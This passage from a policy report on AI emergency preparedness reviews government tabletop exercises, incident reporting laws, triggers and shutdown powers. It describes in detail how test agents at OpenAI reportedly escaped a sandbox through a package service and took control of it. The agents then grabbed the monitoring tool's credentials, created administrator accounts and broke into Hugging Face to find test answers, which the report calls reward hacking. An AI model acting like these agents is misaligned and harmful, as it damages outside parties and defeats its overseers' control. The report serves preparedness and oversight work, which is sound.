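A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate. This is a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible.

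In the first turn, the players' advice depended mainly on whom they suspected:

| Presumed attacker | What players thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

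A government can't easily do all of these at once. If it mobilises forces near Taiwan in the first days, it will struggle to get China's help with a rogue agent a week later. Players in all four exercises therefore suggested investing in attribution, which means establishing who or what is responsible for an attack.

They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

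Some of the most useful findings concerned actions the players wanted to take but couldn't. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but none could be sure the government could do it. The players didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Shutting down the machines would also require help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players proposed building physical off-switches into machines, since an attacker might disable a software switch. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights if physical switches became common.

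In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would presumably also destroy equipment needed for recovery. Players in one exercise pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that the government planned to use to coordinate its response. A single run of the scenario might well have missed this fairly basic point.

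Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others expected vigilantes to wreck equipment the country would need. It is better for officials to have this argument before a crisis than while writing the first public statement.

### An AI-designed virus and a race for AGI

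*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a larger set of exercises. RAND ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

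The players disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them altogether. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Restricting models could hold back medical research and commerce, but focusing on those people works only if the government knows who they are.

They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. This is a sensible choice however either dispute is resolved, because a surveillance system can detect a new virus whether it was designed by a person or an AI, or came from bats. Public health experts also wanted such systems long before AI could design viruses, so the exercise may have been more useful for deciding what to fund first than for discovering anything specific to AI.

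*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier RAND scenario about competition between governments, which RAND ran six times. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A US company then announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks Washington for support. The players had to decide whether to believe the company, which had an obvious interest in being believed, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

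### The European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

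The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company therefore meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. The players also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on the developer's own risk assessment.

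Even so, the government had some leverage in the first turn. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can close criminals' accounts, watch for suspicious requests and tighten the model's safeguards. The government can press the developer to do so, and public funding and contracts give it a reason to cooperate.

In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it independently, and modify it to remove whatever safeguards it has. The developer has no accounts to close and can't recall the downloaded copies. Restrictions on FlowGPT would now mainly inconvenience law-abiding customers, because the criminals could switch to the other model.

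A response plan that relied entirely on the developer's cooperation would have worked for only one turn of the exercise. The government can still protect likely targets, pursue the criminals, warn exposed organisations and work with allies, but these measures are slower or depend on earlier preparation. For example, the players found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed important systems were to attacks using AI, so they couldn't decide which to protect first.

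The players also spent a lot of time debating what they were facing. Criminals attack companies every day, and nobody had settled how many attacks, or how serious, would amount to a national crisis. The players wanted triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that set off a planned response. A threshold such as "two hospitals unable to admit patients for a day" might be somewhat arbitrary, but a cabinet could choose it calmly beforehand instead of arguing about it during a crisis.

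The sessions gave officials practice, but they also served the organisers. Participants called for independent technical evaluation of AI risks, which seems right given what happened to them in the exercise. Such evaluation is also the work of the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the sessions.

### CISA's exercises and playbook

On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They practised sharing information and coordinating their response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system.

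Participants said that such an attack would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). After an ordinary intrusion, a company can often reinstall a clean copy of its software. If an attacker has tampered with a model's training data, however, the model may behave normally until it receives a particular kind of request, and the last clean copy may be months old.

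The exercise suited everyone who attended. CISA needed the companies' trust because it wanted them to report incidents voluntarily. The companies, which included OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, could influence a playbook that the government would later ask them to follow. The event was also good publicity for businesses that sell protection for AI systems, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. CISA's announcement included approving statements from executives of ten companies.

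CISA then tested a draft of the playbook in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Most organisers of AI exercises have not gone this far. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with it.

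CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but in September 2025 its web page on the exercises still listed only two and described the playbook as a future document. The page may simply not have been maintained, but it does not suggest an active programme.

CISA's position has since become less certain. The White House set up a new AI task force in 2026, and Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA had been missing from public discussion of it. Experts warned that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. Building those working relationships was a major aim of the 2024 exercises.

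CISA still works on AI security. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of recommendations for developers, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The document covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that breach their operator's controls. In the 2024 exercise, the AI system was instead the target of an attack. The agencies recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

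The recommendation doesn't specify how often developers should hold the drills, and developers can ignore it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the government's advice on securing test environments its most detailed so far, but notes that it is voluntary.

### Rehearsals at AI companies

AI companies also hold their own exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic's frontier safety policy included incident readiness exercises. This published policy sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. Outsiders know little about what companies rehearse or how well they perform.

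Some of the planning appears to concern politics. In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

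The planners assumed that Democrats would respond by moving fast to shut down AI, so they put much of their effort into educating members of Congress. They saw no chance of regulation passing immediately, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

These rehearsals mainly serve the companies. That isn't improper, since a panicked legislature can write bad laws and the companies know things about their models that Congress doesn't. But a company could do very well in such an exercise without getting any better at containing a runaway agent or helping a hospital that has lost power. If executives expect a disaster within a year, the public has more interest in exercises that practice those responses.

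OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. That description could cover both technical and political emergencies. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders cannot tell from either response how much of the work aims to prevent harm and how much aims to protect the company from the reaction to it.

### Where the findings agree

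The exercises with published findings had different crises and players, but several of the same gaps appeared.

| What players lacked | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|
| Attribution | In Robot Insurgency, players could not choose between incompatible responses until they knew who or what had attacked |
| Agreed triggers | European officials debated whether they had a national crisis; players in Viral Uplift debated the thresholds for escalation |
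| Independent technical expertise | European officials could not check a developer's risk assessment; players in Two Moonshots had to judge a company's claim to have built AGI |
| Information from developers and operators | European officials knew only what the developer chose to share; in Robot Insurgency, the government needed data from the owners of affected networks |

The need for attribution depends on the scenario. The European players were told that criminals were responsible, so they could go straight to working out how to stop them. Technical expertise matters in almost any crisis, because officials who can't assess a model don't know how much worse it could get.

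A government's own expertise and the information it gets from developers are partly substitutes. A government with its own evaluators depends less on what a developer tells it, and one that receives full test results needs fewer evaluators, though it will probably need some of both. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and suggested that the government partner with these companies to analyse a dangerous model quickly. That could work well if the model came from a foreign state, but if it came from one of the partners, the government would be asking a company to investigate itself, which is close to the position the European players were in.

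The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because all four sets of exercises used RAND's method and the teams overlapped. Smith, for example, is an author of all three American reports. CISA's exercises are more independent evidence that officials need information from companies, though CISA had set out to study information sharing.

### How far to trust the results

A tabletop exercise can show that a plan doesn't exist. If experienced officials ask who has the authority to shut down a fleet of delivery robots and nobody in the room can answer, they have found a gap worth fixing, however unlikely the scenario. The exercise can also reveal disagreements that would delay a real response. It is much less useful for showing what officials should do.

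Robot Insurgency showed that officials would have to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it, but players' opinions can't be used to estimate the probability that China is responsible or the damage a mistake would do. The right choice depends on both. Suppose that confronting China by mistake would do four times as much damage as cooperating with it by mistake. If p is the probability that China is responsible, the expected damage is 4 × (1 − p) from confrontation and p from cooperation, so confrontation does less expected damage only if p is above 80%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

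The players are also not a representative sample. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 places in total. Current or former government officials filled 17, of which 11 were in the last exercise. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, including 11 of the 12 places in the third exercise. RAND invited people partly because they knew about AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and partly because other invitees recommended them. Officials who think the subject is overblown were probably less likely to come, but they might well help make decisions in a real crisis.

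The choice of players matters because their existing views shape what they recommend. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A different group of players could therefore have given different advice in the same scenario.

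The designers reply that they want a wide range of people because nobody knows which expertise an AI crisis will require, and that short exercises make it practical to invite many groups. This is a good argument for using the exercises to collect problems and ideas, but not for using them to measure how widely a view is held. Even if RAND had chosen its four groups at random, they could all have agreed by chance. If half of all possible groups would ask for a particular capability, all four would ask for it one time in 16. With ten groups, that falls to about one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues accept that they need more runs before they can judge which policies are best.

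Organisers' assumptions also affect the results. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control and withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it is not surprising that players asked for better attribution. The sharp differences in the players' advice are more informative. RAND analysts also decided which parts of the discussion counted as key issues, and the team made small changes to the scenario between runs.

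Donors to the series include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and colleagues reviewed the report. The influence of shared assumptions would be harder to detect than interference by donors, because people who already think a danger is important are more likely to fund or design an exercise about it.

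The designers defend exercises on loss of control by arguing that the harm could be so large that it deserves study even though nobody knows how it would happen. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". That is reasonable as long as nobody later cites the exercise as evidence that the danger is likely. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes closer to using an exercise that way. It draws on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It urges governments to act immediately on the grounds that the most challenging scenarios are increasingly plausible, but it also calls its findings preliminary.

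Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures, held over four years. The game's facilitators found that races to build AI repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. With that many sessions, the pattern is unlikely to be due to one unusual group of players. It could still come partly from the game's rules, which would influence every session in the same way, however many were held.

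The behaviour of the AI is probably the weakest part of the exercises. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread between turns because the spread is scripted, so a group that makes an excellent decision in the first turn gets the same second turn as a group that makes a terrible one. Crimson Contagion had the same fault. Players of Robot Insurgency can discover that they want a way to shut machines down, but they can't find out whether it would have stopped the agents.

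Smith and colleagues at RAND plan to give future players some of the capabilities that earlier groups requested, such as rapid attribution, and see how their discussions change. They may also give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. Comparing groups with and without a capability would show whether it leads to faster or clearer decisions, but not whether those decisions would work against a real agent.

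Software could make the crisis respond to the players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a system in which language models play allies or adversaries and generate new events based on the players' decisions. A group that isolated the right data centre early might then face a smaller outbreak. But a language model playing a rogue agent would base its behaviour on its instructions and on what people have written about rogue agents, so researchers would still have to test real agents to learn how they respond to a shutdown order.

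## Emergency plans, triggers and incident reporting for AI

Officials in the tabletop exercises struggled to agree on when an AI emergency had begun because nobody had decided this beforehand. A working plan also has to specify who watches for trouble, who must tell whom, and who may shut a system down. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and the response showed that much of this planning was still missing.

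### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models got out through flaws in a service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

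The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were passing messages through the package service. On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | After the package service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed |
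| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI, which began stopping the test within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the two events and told Hugging Face |
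| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI responded quickly to the alert on 19 July. Its most damaging mistake came three weeks earlier, when staff correctly traced an alert to a test but let the test continue. The company concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings of May and June, although it may not yet have connected them to the activity.

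It is less clear what governments knew. Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had done the same. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

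OpenAI says the two companies and their outside advisers ran the response themselves. It had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it started adding a protocol for misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) only after the incident. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

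### A more dangerous escape

Suppose a worse incident begins in December 2026, when a Californian company is testing an agent built on a model it already sells worldwide. The agent escapes, uses stolen accounts to copy itself onto a cloud provider's machines, and disables the records systems of hospitals in Ohio and the Netherlands while looking for more computing power. Nobody has been hurt so far.

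| Step | Who would act | On what information | Under what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer's monitoring staff and the hospitals' security staff | Alerts and network records | Control of their own systems |
| Notification | The developer | Evidence linking its agent to the hospitals | State and EU reporting laws; telling the US federal government is voluntary |
| Assessment | The developer, with federal agencies if it invites them | The agent's records and a copy of the model | Mostly voluntary cooperation, backed by subpoenas and search warrants |
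| Containment | The developer, the cloud provider and the FBI | The location of each copy | Contracts and court warrants; in Europe, the AI Act |
| Recovery | The hospitals and the developer | Evidence that no copies remain | Largely their own judgement |

The company has the best information at almost every step, and in the United States it also makes most of the decisions.

### Catching the escape

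In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that include monitoring agents for unexpected activity and protecting the monitors. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents showed why monitors need protection when they obtained credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

More monitoring means more false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 100,000 agent runs a month, of which ten are real escapes. Its monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff have about 1,009 alarms to investigate, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. If they respond only when a second, independent monitor of the same quality agrees, they have about 18 alarms, of which eight are real, but they miss two escapes instead of one. In practice they may miss more, because an agent that gets past one monitor may well get past the other.

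In June, though, OpenAI staff investigated a true alarm, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and decided it wasn't serious enough to stop the test, so false alarms don't explain what happened there.

A government could also do its own monitoring for AI systems that escape control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three threats to the United States: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and users who get past a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the escape scenario, worried employees at the developer don't know whom to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with employees, and auditors based inside companies. It also recommends a federal AI emergency unit, response plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

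A hotline would help an employee who is already alarmed, so it would probably have made little difference in June, when the on-call staff weren't alarmed enough to stop the test. An auditor with no stake in finishing the test might have judged the alert differently.

### Who must be told

Three reporting laws could matter to the company in the example, although New York's has not yet taken effect.

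| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
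| What they must report | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Similar to California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days |
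| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If nobody has been hurt, a company may not have to report an event to California. The 24-hour reporting rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

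In Europe, the company might have to report within two days under the voluntary code if the damage to the Dutch hospital is serious and irreversible. Even that duty would be doubtful if the agent had run on a research model the company never meant to sell. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that purely internal AI tools remain largely outside any formal regime. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype.

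California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet their reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's first AI safety law, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would have been more likely to cover the intrusion, although lawyers could have argued over how much the risk had increased.

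Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. A stronger law would also require OpenAI's competitors to disclose their escapes, but that is no reason to reject the idea.

Reporting an incident to the state doesn't warn the victims either. NIST, NSA and CISA treat coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three separate practices. In the example, the hospitals need a warning within minutes, but the emergency office may not receive the report for up to 15 days.

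### Confidential reports

California exempts AI incident reports from public records requests, and its emergency office will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. The case for secrecy is much the same as for tests of banks and nuclear plants, but secrecy about AI incidents leaves outsiders unable to tell how often models escape. KQED found in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer that question.

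State attorneys general have used more general laws to seek information from OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the model, whereas OpenAI says it was testing the model internally. Alabama opened an investigation, and in November California sued, alleging unfair business practices. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of all the incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

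If the allegation is accurate, the incident the public heard about was one of many, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that took over a company's servers could each count as one loss of control. Regulators could publish the number of incidents at each level of severity, and how long companies took to notice them, without revealing how the agents got out.

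### Deciding how serious it is

If an AI system escapes, someone has to decide whether the escape is a software fault, a crime or a national emergency. Existing cyber plans help only partly. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article from an Australian policy institute, points out that such plans usually cover attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. An AI system could coach someone in making a biological weapon without breaching any of these.

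NIST is trying to adapt American incident response guidance to AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to lead work on bringing AI into incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May 2026, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction included reward hacking, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed updated response guidelines as future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term these agencies now use for advanced AI.

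The two categories would determine which experts handle an incident, but not when to raise the alarm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly.

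A trigger can depend on harm or on a failure of control. Harm is fairly easy to define, and a government can justify acting on it, but people may already have died by then. A failure of control comes earlier and happens far more often. OpenAI reports that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models, so a rule that stopped work whenever an agent tried a forbidden method would stop work constantly.

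Graded triggers are a reasonable compromise. A failed attempt to leave a sandbox might require a review the next day, and a successful one an immediate halt. If an agent made any contact with an outsider's systems, the developer might have to call that outsider and the government. OpenAI is developing such a scale, which covers attempts to cross boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of other companies' security. Under the rules suggested here, the company would have had to halt the test in May, when a team saw an agent on the internet.

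China has gone further in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a potential source of disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Separate national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response, broadly preparation, early warning, handling and review. Chinese cybersecurity rules require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The Strategist calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but a plan is weak evidence that officials could carry it out, as Britain's experience with pandemic planning showed. Chinese law also treats some political speech as a threat to AI security, so an AI emergency there could involve political speech as well as runaway software.

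### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

Most of these arrangements deal with one company at a time. Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, is designed to catch dangers that build up across several companies, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards on all their models. It covers the models that companies use internally and has two layers.

In the first, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send reports in a standard format to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse ranks the reports by severity and passes each to the specialist group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or stolen models. Each group has a playbook ready and is independent of the company concerned. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, receive the reports and that NIST's AI centre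 assess them. Neither body can compel companies to report incidents, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

Mehta wants to test the system in exercises between attacking and defending teams. One useful measure would be time to triage, the time it takes to decide how serious a report is and who should deal with it. An exercise should also score whether the decision was right, because OpenAI's staff dealt with the June alert but reached the wrong decision.

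The second layer sets safety requirements by formula, much as regulators set bank capital. The main formula estimates how much damage a model could do:

**compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1. Suppose a powerful model in a sandbox has 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.02. Its score is 100 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8. A weaker product with 20 units of compute, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.5 scores 5, so it looks more dangerous. If the powerful model escapes and its reach rises to 0.5, its score rises to 45.

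Mehta anticipates part of this problem. The clearinghouse would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, and powerful models would have a minimum value for reach. With a minimum of 0.1, the sandboxed model would score 9. But in July OpenAI didn't know that its agents' reach had changed, so the clearinghouse would not have recalculated the score.

Another formula measures how thoroughly people have tested the model:

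**testing score = sum of (hours × independence × access)**

Under Mehta's formula, a thousand hours of work by fully independent testers count as 200 if the testers can only send the model questions (a weight of 0.2), and as 700 if the company also lets them retrain it (a weight of 0.7). The weights are only illustrative, but the formula sensibly rewards companies for giving outsiders better access.

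A third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, but the score would depend heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A model that scores well as a product could therefore still be seriously dangerous in the laboratory.

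Models with worse scores would face tighter isolation, slower deployment and more audits. The comparison with bank capital has limits, because testing does not protect against faults that the testers missed.

### Shutting it down

The developer can stop the agents on its own machines, and the cloud provider can close the stolen accounts under its terms of service. Copies on other people's computers are harder to stop. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to delete them, as it did in 2021 for malicious software on hundreds of private email servers in the United States, but a warrant would not cover machines in most other countries. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing, but this would not stop copies the provider can't find.

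Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, warns that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks. Brennen recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system until the cause is known. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service. A plan that kept the tests off until engineers understood the agents' behaviour could have prevented the break-in.

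*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers much larger disasters, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For accidental losses of control, such as trading agents that trigger one another, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-outs that people can reset quickly, like a halt on a stock exchange. If an AI system deliberately works against human control, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials escalate step by step. They might first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and data centres, and finally cut off electricity.

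The Hugging Face incident fits neither type well. The agents were trying to get test answers, and no one has shown that they aimed to take control from people, but they adapted when people blocked them. OpenAI in effect tripped a circuit-breaker on 5 July by taking the package service offline. Within two days of a rebuilt service going into use, agents found another way out. Gruetzemacher accepts that the types can overlap. In this case, it would have been safer to treat an accidental escape as if the agents were opponents.

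Officials could abuse the emergency powers that the stronger measures require. Governments have shut down the internet to stifle protests, and an official could use a supposed rogue AI as a pretext for doing the same. In the United States, a 1934 law that predates AI lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. A law written for AI emergencies could be narrower. It could specify which systems officials may shut down, require a court or legislature to approve any extension, and end the power automatically after a few days.

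Even honest officials would find it hard to decide when to shut down a network. Suppose a shutdown costs $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the threat is real. It is worthwhile on average if the chance of a real threat is above 2%. But at 2%, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be false alarms. After two or three of these, officials would probably wait for more proof, and by then it could be too late.

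Some of these options disappear when anyone can download a model, as players in the European tabletop exercise discovered. The model's developer may also not know about an incident that it ought to report. Theft has a similar effect, so Wasil and colleagues want strong protection for a powerful model before its developer finishes building it. Once copies are outside the developer's control, officials can only look for dangerous ones, cut off the computers that run them and protect likely targets.

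### Making sure it is over

The hospitals can restore their records from backups, but they first need to know that the agent won't come back. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes between containing an AI system and removing the threat, because the agent could return if officials reopen the networks after containment alone.

OpenAI's experience shows how easily a cleanup can miss something. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Over the next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 29 July, four days after OpenAI said it had stopped all use of the main research model, the company shut down another version from the same family.

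NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. California's law does not require this, so the company in the example could restart its test whenever it chose.

Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing society for the damage a shutdown would do, for example with backup power and reserves of food and medicine. If preparation cut the cost of the shutdown above from $2 billion to $500 million, officials could justify shutting down at a probability of 0.5% instead of 2%. The same preparations would help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money is unlikely to be wasted. Gruetzemacher's claim that such spending is politically easy looks optimistic, because many of the shortages found in Crimson Contagion remained when COVID-19 arrived.

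### Why companies don't prepare together

Companies have little reason to pay for much of this. Suppose a response team costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $60 million of expected damage, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. The team would bring society a net gain of $50 million while leaving the developer $5 million worse off. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies underinvest in coordination for this reason, and because precise commitments would limit what they could do under competitive pressure. Their published safety policies focus on preventing accidents and contain little about how companies would respond to one together.

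Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, when and with what resources. The authority would then compare the plans to find conflicts that no company could discover by reading its own. For example, the developer might expect the cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent, while the cloud provider is waiting for a request from the FBI.

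Filing a plan takes little effort, so companies could fill the registry with vague promises. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. The bond is the stronger idea, but it gives a company a reason to set its triggers so high that they are never met, so the authority would need the power to reject such a plan.

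Drills and real incidents would add new scenarios to the registry, and the Hugging Face intrusion would make a good one. While investigating, Hugging Face found the network name of OpenAI's package service, and OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked about its own data, and the companies did not match their evidence until three days later. If each had already known whom to call and which records to compare, they might have worked out sooner that they were investigating the same agents.

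## Approving AI models before release or testing their developers continually

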